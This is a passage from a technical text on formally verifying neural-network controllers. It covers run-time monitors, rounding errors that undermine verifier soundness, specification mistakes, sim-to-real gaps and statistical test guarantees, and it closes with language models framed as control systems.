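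Sometimes no command satisfies all the conditions. At 45 metres, the filter above requires braking of at least 3.75 m/s². If a truck is following so closely that the car must not brake harder than 3 m/s², the two requirements conflict, even though each may be reasonable alone. Engineers therefore have to prove that there is always a command that satisfies both. They also have to verify the barrier function itself. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking learned certificates while the system runs.

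### What the monitor must measure

A supervisor can act only on the information its sensors and software provide. Jäger and colleagues' robot estimates the curvature of its path from nearby waypoints. Using a short stretch of path makes the estimate noisy and causes false alarms. A long stretch can smooth out a sharp bend, so that the decision module uses a safe set that is too large. Jäger and colleagues chose the longer stretch for the physical robot to avoid false alarms, at the risk of missing a real danger.

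Monitoring is harder when it relies on cameras. In their Road Runner experiments, Fulton and colleagues located dangerous objects by matching parts of the screen with stored pictures, and the shield applied its rules to those positions. If the matching misses an object, the shield will not stop the agent from running into it. Giving the monitor a separate camera helps only if that camera does not fail under the same conditions as the controller's, and glare can blind both. If both fail, the fallback should not need the missing information. Stopping on a snow-covered runway is one example.

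### When the plant stops matching its model

ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, checks during operation whether the assumptions of a safety proof still hold. It turns the verified model into formulas that a computer can evaluate from measurements with ordinary arithmetic. These formulas check whether the proof allows the controller's command and whether the model allows the plant's response. A separate proof shows that passing these checks means the measured behaviour fits the model. If a check fails, the monitor can switch to a fallback, as in Simplex.

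The car is again travelling at 20 metres per second, 42 metres from an obstacle. The model assumes it can brake at 5 metres per second squared and so needs 40 metres to stop, which is why the supervisor has not yet intervened. But the road is wet, and the car can brake at only 3. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the model predicts a speed of 19.5 metres per second, while the true speed is 19.7. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.1, measurement error could explain the whole difference, so the monitor has to wait for at least one more reading.

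The alarm then correctly signals that the safety proof no longer applies, but it cannot prevent the collision. The car needs about 67 metres to stop on this road, so it will hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second however quickly the monitor reacts. The fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing, and the proof that this fallback is safe relied on the same wrong braking rate.

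The car has to detect that the grip is worse than the proof assumes while there is still room to respond. A brief brake test at 100 metres would reveal the poor grip in time. Alternatively, the engineers can base the proof on the worst grip they expect. If that grip limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car has to start braking about 27 metres earlier, even on a dry road.

When a system detects that its model is wrong, one existing method is to choose actions that reduce the gap between prediction and measurement. This seems to work when the errors are small and occasional, but Fulton and colleagues consider it unprincipled. They would rather have the system learn a new model and derive provably safe control rules from it. In an exploratory experiment, an agent that learned the effects of its own actions produced better safety rules than its designers had supplied. However, a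 new proof takes time, and the car on the wet road would hit the obstacle in less than four seconds.

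## From the verified network to the running code

A monitor can detect that a car brakes worse than its model assumes. The controller can also differ from its model. Most verifiers treat a neural network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the computer in a car or aircraft rounds the result of most calculations. The deployed network is therefore a slightly different function from the one in the proof, and it can change when the same weights run on another processor.

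### Rounding and the order of addition

Single-precision numbers, the usual format for neural networks, have 24 significant binary digits. They can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. So in single precision

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴ before the subtraction. Double precision has 53 digits and gives the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first.

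A neuron may add up thousands of terms, and ONNX, the file format in which verifiers usually receive networks, does not specify the order in which they are added. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why the order varies. Graphics processors split a sum into parts that run in parallel. Software libraries choose an algorithm for each operation depending on the workload, and may merge neighbouring layers to save time.

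### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. Most work on soundness has aimed for theoretical soundness.

Bounds computed with interval arithmetic can hold for the exact network but fail for the running code. A careful implementation rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact result. It also contains the computed result if the deployed network uses the same precision and adds the terms in the same order, because each rounded step then stays inside the corresponding interval.

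If the deployed network adds terms in a different order from the verifier, its result can fall outside the verifier's interval. Suppose a verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ in single precision. Every step is exact, so its interval is the single number 2²⁴ + 2. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and adds 1 twice rounds back to 2²⁴ both times. Szász and colleagues prove that if the deployment environment allows every order, an interval computed in one order will, for some sum, miss a result that another order produces. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not reliably give the extreme result, and they suspect that finding the order that gives it is NP-hard. Linear bound propagation has the same weakness, because for a sum of constants it reduces to interval arithmetic.

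To see whether real tools are vulnerable, Szász and colleagues made versions of a network for recognising handwritten MNIST digits whose behaviour depends on how the computer does the arithmetic. These altered networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. Switching between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic was enough to cause the drop in accuracy in two of them. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 98.11 per cent when it received ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent when it received them singly.

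They then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on these networks. A verifier that was sound in deployment would have certified no images. All ten configurations passed on the easiest of three order-sensitive networks, and four passed on the middle one. But all ten wrongly certified images on the hardest one and on a precision-sensitive network, so none was sound in deployment.

Szász and colleagues built these networks to deceive verifiers, so the result does not measure how often ordinary networks fail. The hardest network also kept its full accuracy in all eight environments they tried, so certifying it is a mistake only if other orders can occur in use. This qualification does not apply to the precision result, which matters most to someone who has to verify a network from a supplier they don't trust.

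### Rounding in ordinary networks

Murray (2026), *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides some evidence about ordinary networks. This kind of certification uses the margin m by which the winning class outscores a rival at input x, and an upper limit L on how fast that margin can change as the input changes. If m > Lε for every rival, no input within distance ε of x can get a different label. Murray tested a certifier that uses exact fractions and has been formally proved correct, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

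Murray tested three normally trained image classifiers, looking for pairs of ordinary images that would refute a certificate at the usual distances, 0.141 to 0.3, and found none. Specially chosen inputs did produce false certificates, at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. The search was incomplete, but its results suggest that rounding is a minor problem for networks like these.

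Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, which reduced test accuracy by less than two percentage points. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. It refuted 2.5 per cent of certificates on Fashion MNIST and 7.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, both harder image collections. A certifier that models only real-number arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the normal ones, so its guarantee depends on an unchecked assumption that rounding errors are small.

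Verification competitions have also had to handle borderline cases. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and the rules could count both as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues checked every counterexample with one fixed version of a reference program. If the computed output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that these verdicts still depend on rounding in the reference program.

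### Putting the rounding into the proof

Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error separately and subtract it from the margin. If a neuron adds n products, then in any order the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, treated as three products, the limit is about 6, which comfortably covers the actual error of 1. This avoids the problem of unknown order by accepting a wider bound.

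Carrying these errors through the layers gives a limit E₀ on the error in the margin at x, and a limit E₁ that holds at every input within distance ε. The certificate then requires

m − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0

where m is now the computed margin. Both error terms are necessary because L applies only to the exact network. The argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, from there to the exact margin at a nearby input, and finally to the computed margin at that input.

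The method loses some certificates. Running the network in double precision before deployment, to measure how large the errors and the neurons' values really are, recovers part of the loss:

| Test set | Certified, rounding ignored | Certified, rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST characters (62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
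| HIGGS particle data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The effect is largest for CIFAR-10 because rounding errors grow with the size of the input vector. For CIFAR-10, that size is about 200 times the distance being certified, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST model in the table. The new certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual distances. In 16-bit arithmetic, it certified nothing on any network.

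The theory behind these certificates covers ReLU and similar activations but not tanh, whose computation involves rounding, and it does not model special-purpose hardware. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

All of these networks are classifiers. For a controller, the closed-loop proof may already allow for rounding error. The zonotope proof for the cart covers any disturbing force of up to 0.1 newtons. If rounding changes the network's command by at most 0.001 newtons, the same proof holds for the deployed controller with disturbances of up to 0.099 newtons. The 0.001-newton limit still has to be established, and a bound like Murray's is one way to do so.

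### Making the arithmetic predictable

Engineers can also restrict the deployment instead of widening the bounds. If the computer always adds in one known order, with known precision and rounding, interval bounds that follow the same order are practically sound. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind. But the proof then depends on details such as the batch size or library version, which people usually change without thinking about safety.

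Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as every intermediate sum fits in the format. Fixed-point formats, which store each value as a whole number of small steps, share this property, and the rounding error in each multiplication has a fixed limit. Many deployed networks are already quantised, meaning converted to use 8-bit integers, to save memory and power.

A quantised network is a new function, so a proof about the original weights doesn't apply to it. Cordeiro and colleagues describe verifiers that work directly on the quantised network, using either integer programming or solvers that operate on individual bits. Another approach is to apply ordinary software verifiers to the network's code. This comes closest to checking what runs, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these verifiers handle the size and complexity of neural network code poorly. Murray cites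 a benchmark of networks with up to 170,000 parameters, on which these verifiers solved only a few instances.

### Errors in the verifier

A theoretically sound method can still produce false proofs if its implementation has a bug. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such bugs using 26 small networks trained to contain 206 hidden counterexamples. Standard search methods fail to find these counterexamples, so a verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports of these properties must be wrong. The benchmark also includes instances without a planted counterexample, so that a developer can't assume every property is false.

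Three of the four verifiers tested wrongly verified some instances. The 2023 version of Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, wrongly verified 29 of the 206 instances. α,β-CROWN wrongly verified 10 when it split neurons and 7 when it split the input range. NeuralSAT wrongly verified 10 and 4 in the same modes. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou wrongly verified none, but neither could handle the vision transformers, which account for 20 of the hidden counterexamples.

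α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they use the same library to compute bounds. For layers that average over small patches of an image, the library assumed that the patches never overlap, and it returned wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed this. The case also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

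Marabou had made a similar mistake at VNN-COMP 2023, where it reported every instance of a vision transformer benchmark as verified. Zhou and colleagues write that this result was later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. This is another reason for caution about ACT's perfect score on the transformer benchmark in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues state that every instance in the competition's 2025 version of SoundnessBench has a counterexample, but passing such a test rules out only the bugs that its networks trigger.

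A more general remedy is for the verifier to write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the absolute-value network and the property y ≤ 1.5, the proof shows that assuming y > 1.5 leads to the contradiction 1.5 < 1 in both cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every x and that each contradiction follows. It does not repeat the search that found the proof, so it can be short enough for people to verify.

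Marabou can produce proofs of this kind. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the checker too. Researchers have also written a checker in Imandra, a language that supports both exact arithmetic and proofs about programs, but the exact arithmetic makes it slower. Proof size will be another obstacle. The stability proof for the lidar quadrotor involved examining 2.7 billion subregions, and at 100 bytes each, a complete record would fill 270 gigabytes.

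Even a correctly checked proof applies only to the network and arithmetic it describes. The certifier that Murray refuted had been formally proved correct but still issued false certificates, because the proof assumed real-number arithmetic.

### From metres to network inputs

Engineers write requirements in metres and seconds, but networks usually receive rescaled numbers. Suppose a braking network must command at least 4 metres per second squared whenever an obstacle is 40 to 60 metres away and the car is travelling at 20 to 25 metres per second. The surrounding software converts distance d, speed v and the network's output o as follows:

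s = (d − 100)/50, t = (v − 15)/5, braking = 2.5(o + 1)

In the network's units, o must be at least 0.6 whenever s is between −1.2 and −0.8 and t is between 1 and 2. If the specification's author divides by 100 instead of 50, s runs from −0.6 to −0.4, which corresponds to obstacles 70 to 80 metres away. The verifier may then return a valid proof that does not cover the dangerous distances.

Users can also specify the property backwards. In VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, the user describes a counterexample, and the property holds if no input matches the description. Here the user should specify o < 0.6. A user who forgets to reverse the condition specifies o ≥ 0.6 instead. If no input matches that, the tool reports success, although the network never brakes hard enough.

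Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between physical and network variables the embedding gap. This gap also affects discrete inputs. If a switch is either off (0) or on (1), specifications often allow every value in between because listing the cases makes verification slower. The verifier may then return a counterexample with the switch at 0.97, which can never occur.

In the specification language Vehicle, engineers state the requirement in physical units together with the conversion formulas, and a compiler produces the query for the verifier. The compiler can also export the result to a proof assistant for use in a proof about the whole system. The formulas in the specification must still match those in the vehicle's software. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear conditions, such as the stopping condition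 v² ≤ 2ad, which version 1.0 could not express.

### After every update

A proof applies to one set of weights, so a retrained or fine-tuned network has no guarantee until someone verifies it again. Verification times vary widely. Murray's method starts with a calculation that depends on the weights, which took between 2.8 and 192 seconds for the networks tested, and then takes a few milliseconds per input. The proof for the lidar racing car took about 36,500 hours of runs.

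A small update may not need a new search if the old proof left some margin. The absolute-value network has four weights of size 1, and its output never exceeds 1, while the limit is 1.5. If no weight changes by more than 0.1, each hidden neuron outputs at most 1.1 and only one is on at a time, so the output is at most 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the property still holds. If the weights change by up to 0.3, the bound rises to 1.69, which is over the limit, so the verifier has to run again. These bounds grow with each layer, so in a deep network this shortcut works only for very small changes.

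Certificates can also save work when the weights change. If a Lyapunov function proved stability for the old weights, engineers can first check whether it works for the new ones, and train another only if it doesn't. For a controller that keeps learning while it operates, even this is likely to be too slow. A verified supervisor avoids the problem because its proof doesn't depend on the network's weights. But the supervisor's own calculations also contain rounding errors, so its safety margin has to allow for them.

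## From the modelled plant to the physical system

A controller can run exactly as verified and still fail because the equations for the plant are wrong. Every closed-loop proof needs such equations, and engineers commonly leave out friction, delays, wear, sensor faults and the behaviour of other people and vehicles, either to keep the analysis manageable or because nobody has measured them.

### How a small omission changes the outcome

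The proof for the braking car lets it travel at 20 metres per second until it is 40 metres from the obstacle, because it assumes braking of 5 metres per second squared. If worn brakes manage only 4, the car needs 400/8 = 50 metres. After 40 metres it is still travelling at

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 40) = √80 ≈ 9 metres per second

In general, a car that travels at speed v and brakes at the last moment its proof allows hits the obstacle at

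v √(1 − a_real/a_model)

Because of the square root, even tiny errors matter. Brakes that are 1 per cent weaker than the model assumes leave the car with 10 per cent of its speed. The table gives the speed at impact for several omissions, each on its own:

| Omission | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Brakes are 1 per cent weaker | 2.0 m/s |
| Distance sensor reads 1 metre too far | 3.2 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.1 seconds late | 4.5 m/s |
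| Obstacle moves towards the car at 1 m/s | 6.4 m/s |
| Brakes are 20 per cent weaker | 8.9 m/s |

Some omissions are harmless. This model also ignores air resistance, which would help the car stop. But it isn't always obvious whether an omitted effect would help or hurt, as a pendulum benchmark from the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition shows.

In that benchmark, a pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, and a network must bring it to between 0 and 1 radian within half a second and keep it there for another half second. The network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque constant in between. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified that the network does this. But immrax, which assumes continuous updates, found a violation in which the pendulum, starting from the largest angle and velocity, is still more than 1 radian from upright after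 half a second.

Each verdict is correct for its own model. The loop without the delay fails, although one would expect the delay to make control harder. This is probably because the network weakens its command as the pendulum picks up speed, and holding an old command postpones the weakening, so the pendulum arrives slightly sooner. An engineer therefore can't assume that a proof for an ideal, continuous controller is either stricter or more lenient than a proof for the sampled one.

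The benchmark also sets friction to zero, although friction would slow the pendulum's return. It sets gravity to 1, about a tenth of Earth's value if lengths are in metres. The benchmark is a fair test of the tools, but the result is not reliable for a physical pendulum.

A formal model can also disagree with the simulator in which the network learned. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) examined two driving networks that had performed flawlessly in their simulations and found numerous counterexamples, using a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The paper attributes these to the simulator, including how it models other drivers and picks starting conditions, but acknowledges that in other cases the formal model could be at fault. This argument compares neither the simulator nor the formal model with a real road,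 so the disagreement alone does not show which is more realistic.

### Verified controllers on real machines

Two years before the segment-by-segment proof for the lidar racing car, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues verified simpler controllers for the same kind of car in *Case Study* (2019), then used them to drive the car. The car starts within a 20-centimetre range in the middle of a hallway and drives for 7 seconds, rounding one right-angle turn. The safety property is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall.

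They trained 12 networks that steer using 21 laser distances. The verifier proved the property for seven of them and ran out of time or crashed on the other five. Each network then drove the real car ten times in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model, with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered. Adding up the results for different groups of networks gives the following numbers of runs without a crash:

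| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Verified (7) | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Not verified (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Trained with DDPG (6) | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Trained with TD3 (6) | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

The verified networks crashed the car in 6 of 70 runs even under the better conditions, although verification implied that they would never crash. The test was also less strict than the verified property, because a run counted as safe if the car merely avoided hitting a wall. The crashes came from lidar faults, which the verified model did not include. When a laser beam reflects off a shiny surface, the sensor reports that nothing is there, and *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the result as an apparent gap in the wall.

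When the surfaces were covered, verified and unverified networks did about equally well, at 91 and 90 per cent respectively, so the table doesn't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour. With the surfaces uncovered, the choice of training algorithm (DDPG or TD3) mattered much more than whether a network had been verified. One verified DDPG network crashed in all ten runs. In a simulation that randomly removed five laser readings near the turn, the same network was safe only 24 per cent of the time. The researchers could therefore reproduce the fault easily once they knew about it, but they could not train a network to withstand it.

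Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, replace the proof with a statistical check in a simulator and then test the controllers on hardware. They train a network, test it from random starting states, add any failures to the training set and train again. Once a network passes, they enlarge the set of starting states and repeat the process. They claim with 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of the simulated scenarios violate the safety limits or fall below a minimum level of performance.

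These networks had larger regions than a linear controller with a Lyapunov certificate for a linear model of the plant: 6 times as large for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. If these figures are ratios of volume, both mean that the regions were about 1.6 times as wide in each direction, because the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. On the physical cart-pole, all the final controllers worked, even with a large fan blowing at it. On the physical quadrotor, the networks completed the course in the fan's wind, but the certified linear controller failed. Its certificate did not account for the wind or for the difference between the linear model and the aircraft.

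Networks that pass the statistical check can fail on the physical system too. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, applied the method to networks small enough for a microcontroller. For each training method, they flew the best network that had passed on the real quadrotor. A plain network completed the course. A "residual" controller, which adds a network's output to that of a fixed linear controller, crashed at both 50 and 100 steps per second. They attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which was designed for an approximate model of the quadrotor. The residual controller had done better than the plain network in a detailed simulator from the quadrotor's manufacturer, where the mismatch with that model was small. They do not say how many flights each controller made, so the result does not show how often such failures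 happen.

This crash also weakens a proposal by Curcio and colleagues to use the size of the verified region to judge whether a controller is ready for the real world. In their tests, networks from the end of training had larger regions and transferred better than networks from an early stage. But the later networks had also trained for longer, which may explain the difference. In the newer experiments, the controller that crashed was a residual controller, the type with the larger verified regions on average. At 50 steps per second, residual controllers reached 94 per cent of the possible enlargement, against 82 per cent for the others.

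A large region shows that a controller tolerates the variation in its simulator, which was random noise that averages to zero. The mismatch between a simulator and the physical system is often a constant error. If each of the 200 braking commands in a four-second stop has an independent random error of about 1 per cent, the errors mostly cancel and the stopping distance typically changes by about 3 centimetres. Brakes that are always 1 per cent weak add 40 centimetres to the stopping distance.

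### Making the model cover more

The most direct remedy is to add a disturbance to the model and prove the property for every disturbance up to some limit. The earlier proof for the cart on its track allowed disturbing forces of up to 0.1 newtons. A one-degree slope pushes a 1-kilogram cart with 0.17 newtons, so the proof does not apply to a track with that slope.

The cart's proof can allow for a larger disturbance with little drawback. With the law u = −p − 2v, each newton of disturbance moves the cart by at most one extra metre. Without any disturbance the cart stays within 1.07 metres of the target, and the specification allows 3, so a new proof could allow 1.5 newtons, enough for a slope of 8 degrees. Allowing for weaker brakes has a larger effect on the car. If its proof has to hold for braking as weak as 4 metres per second squared, the car must start braking 10 metres earlier at every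 stop, even when its brakes are new. In the spacecraft-docking benchmark, the margin is already thin, and allowing for even a small disturbance could make the proof impossible.

Engineers often get the limit on the disturbance from conformance testing. They give the machine and the model the same commands, compare the results, and widen the model until it can reproduce everything they measured. Suppose a car takes between 40.5 and 44 metres to stop from 20 metres per second in ten tests. These distances correspond to braking rates between 4.55 and 4.94 metres per second squared, so a model that allows any rate from 4.5 to 5 covers all ten. A proof for this model requires the car to start braking at least 44.4 metres from the obstacle.

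Conformance testing can refute a model but can't prove that it is wide enough to cover the machine's behaviour. Even if ten stops fit the model, the eleventh might take 60 metres because of wet leaves and fall outside it. The method also requires time on the real machine, and if the tests are gentle, the resulting model will be too narrow for emergencies. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) are attempts to use a function to describe the gap between a simulator and a machine.

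### Learning the model together with its error

If nobody has reliable equations for the plant, engineers can learn a model of it from recorded data and account for the model's error in the proof. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues, 2025) does this for plants with noisy measurements. Gaussian process regression fits a function to data and estimates the uncertainty at each point, which is larger where there are few data. The method converts this uncertainty into a bound on the model's error that holds with a stated probability.

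The method then divides the state space into cells and calculates, for each pair of cells, lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from one to the other in one step. A standard model checker uses these bounds to check the specification, such as "reach the target with probability at least 0.95 while avoiding the unsafe areas". It sorts the starting states into those from which the system satisfies the specification, those from which it does not, and those for which the data are inconclusive.

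A one-step example shows how model error creates the inconclusive set. Suppose the learned model predicts that the next state is 1.2x, with an error of at most 0.05, and the next state must stay below 1. Whatever the error within that bound, the requirement holds if x is below about 0.79 and fails if x is above 0.875. Between these values the verdict is "unknown". If more data reduce the maximum error to 0.01, the unknown range shrinks to between 0.825 and about 0.842.

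The computation grows only polynomially with the number of data points and cells, but the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method also assumes that the true function belongs to a certain class of smooth functions, with a known limit on how much it varies. This limit plays the same role as the slope limit that any conclusion from samples needs. The method also requires a known value for a parameter that limits how often large measurement errors occur. Skovbekk and colleagues point out that many earlier methods relied on guessed constants in the error bound, which strictly speaking invalidates their guarantees, and they derive limits for these constants instead.

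*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) searches control software for faults that could cause physical damage, using a water tank and a car engine as test cases. It models the plant as a neural network plus an error, and takes an upper limit on this error as given. The tool discards every sequence of software decisions that it can prove safe and searches the rest for a violation. Any violation it finds in the original system is real even if the limit is wrong. But if the limit is too low, the tool may discard a dangerous sequence as safe.

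### What a number of successful runs is worth

Testing the real machine avoids the need for a model, but the guarantee becomes statistical. If each run fails with probability p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n runs without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate is therefore at most about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. For small n, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. By that formula, the networks that drove the racing car safely in ten runs out of ten could still crash in up to 26 per cent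 of runs, at the same confidence level.

The statistical checks by Curcio and colleagues follow the same logic. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of scenarios fail, a tester who fixes the number of runs in advance needs 459 successes in a row. A simulator can complete these runs quickly, but the claim then applies only to the simulator. Cao and colleagues note that resetting the hardware to cover all the starting conditions is impractical, so they tested a few difficult cases instead. Those tests are useful for finding faults, but they cannot support the same statistical claim because the cases are not a random sample.

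Confidence in a test result also weakens when a method alternates between training and testing until a network passes. A network that fails in more than 1 per cent of scenarios has up to a 1 per cent chance of passing the 459-run test by luck. If training produces 20 such networks in a row and each takes a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes can reach 18 per cent. To keep the overall risk at 1 per cent, the tester can allow each attempt a risk of only 0.05 per cent, which raises the number of runs per test from 459 to 757.

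All these tests use new runs that played no part in the design. Scenario bounds allow engineers to use the same runs for both. Suppose they choose d design parameters by solving a convex optimisation problem, one in which every local optimum is a global one, so that the design meets its requirement in all n recorded scenarios. The probability that the design's true failure rate exceeds ε is then at most

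the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With one parameter, such as a braking distance set to the longest of n test stops, this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the 95 per cent limit is again about 3/n. With ten parameters it is about 16/n, because a more flexible design can fit the recorded scenarios more closely without working as well in new ones. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and a network may have thousands of weights, so this bound doesn't apply to it. That is why testers usually check a trained network on new runs.

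Conformal prediction gives a limit on a prediction error without assuming anything about the form of the model. It requires only that the recorded cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Among eleven stops, for example, each is then equally likely to be the longest, so the chance that the eleventh is longer than all of the previous ten is at most 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If an engineer records 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest as the limit, the next error will stay within it with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

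An engineer can apply this to a whole run by recording only the largest prediction error in each run. The limit then has a 95 per cent probability of holding throughout a new run. This avoids the problem with the camera-guided aircraft, whose error limits held for nearly every picture but often failed at some point during a run. A reachability proof can use the limit as its disturbance bound, and the final guarantee then holds with the same probability.

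The 95 per cent coverage is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineer might have collected. With 99 recordings, the true coverage for a particular set typically differs from 95 per cent by about two percentage points. More recordings reduce this variation.

### When future runs differ from the sample

All these statistical guarantees depend on future runs resembling the recorded ones. Suppose a car fails to stop in time on 0.1 per cent of dry trips and 20 per cent of wet trips. If 1 per cent of the test trips are wet, the overall failure rate is 0.3 per cent. In a winter when 40 per cent of trips are wet, the rate is 8 per cent, although neither the car nor its controller has changed.

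If engineers know how the mix of conditions will change, they can reweight the test data, and conformal prediction has a weighted version that does the same. Here each wet test would count 40 times and each dry test about 0.6 times. But only about ten of the 1,000 tests are wet, so the estimate depends heavily on those ten.

Sometimes engineers know only that no condition will be more than r times as common in operation as in the tests. The failure rate can then be at most r times as high, so the limit after n successful runs rises from 3/n to 3r/n. With r = 40, the limit after a thousand successful tests is 12 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. If the tests included no snow, r is infinite for snow and there is no guarantee.

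Adaptive conformal methods make no assumptions about how conditions will change. They widen the predicted range after every miss and narrow it slightly after every success. In a common version with a target miss rate of 5 per cent and a typical step size, the average miss rate over 1,000 predictions lies between 3 and 7 per cent, even if someone chooses the data to cause misses. This average can be misleading for safety, because the misses may all occur in the first minute on ice. The method also sometimes stays within these limits only by predicting a range that covers every possible outcome, which is of no use to the controller. A run-time monitor can treat a cluster of misses as a sign that the model no longer fits, but by then it may be too late to stop.

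Feedback causes a different problem, because the controller influences the data it encounters. Suppose engineers record prediction errors while a cautious controller brakes gently, then use the resulting error limit to design a controller that brakes later and harder. The new controller heats the brakes more, which weakens them, so the old recordings no longer represent the plant's behaviour. Other drivers may also react differently to a car that brakes late. The recorded errors and the new ones are therefore not exchangeable, even if the weather and the road are unchanged.

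The steps within a run are not independent either, because each state depends on the one before. In the cart-pole experiments by Curcio and colleagues, each run lasted 1,000 control steps. Counting these as 1,000 successes would give an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate per step, but the formula requires independent trials, and each run is only one trial. After a single successful run, the upper limit on the failure rate per run is 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

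The simplest solution is to freeze the controller before collecting data, treat each complete run as one data point, and collect enough runs under the conditions of use. The statistical guarantee then includes the effects of feedback, because the recorded runs already contain them. However, every change to the controller requires a new set of runs, about 300 without a failure for a 1 per cent limit on the failure probability.

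## Language models treated as control systems

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, also runs in a loop in which each output becomes part of the next input. Several researchers have therefore applied Kalman's two questions to conversations, asking whether a user's messages can steer the model to a given output and whether the text shows what state the model is in.

### State, input and output in a conversation

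A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a control system. The state is the whole sequence of tokens so far. The input at each step is either a token from the user or nothing, in which case the model supplies the token. The output is the last few tokens. The system is deterministic if the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) and random otherwise.

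Models have a limited context window of c tokens. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, write the loop for such a window as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + b u(t), with u(t) = π(φ(x(t)))

Here x(t) holds the last c tokens, A shifts them by one place and drops the oldest, and b inserts the new one. The network φ computes the scores that π uses to pick the new token. The system has the same form as the closed loop of a cart and its controller, with the text as the plant.

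Kalman's controllability test is useless for language models because they all pass it. A user who types enough tokens to fill the context window can put any text in it. Bhargava and colleagues therefore exclude prompts that simply contain the target output and ask which outputs the model will generate after some allowed prompt.

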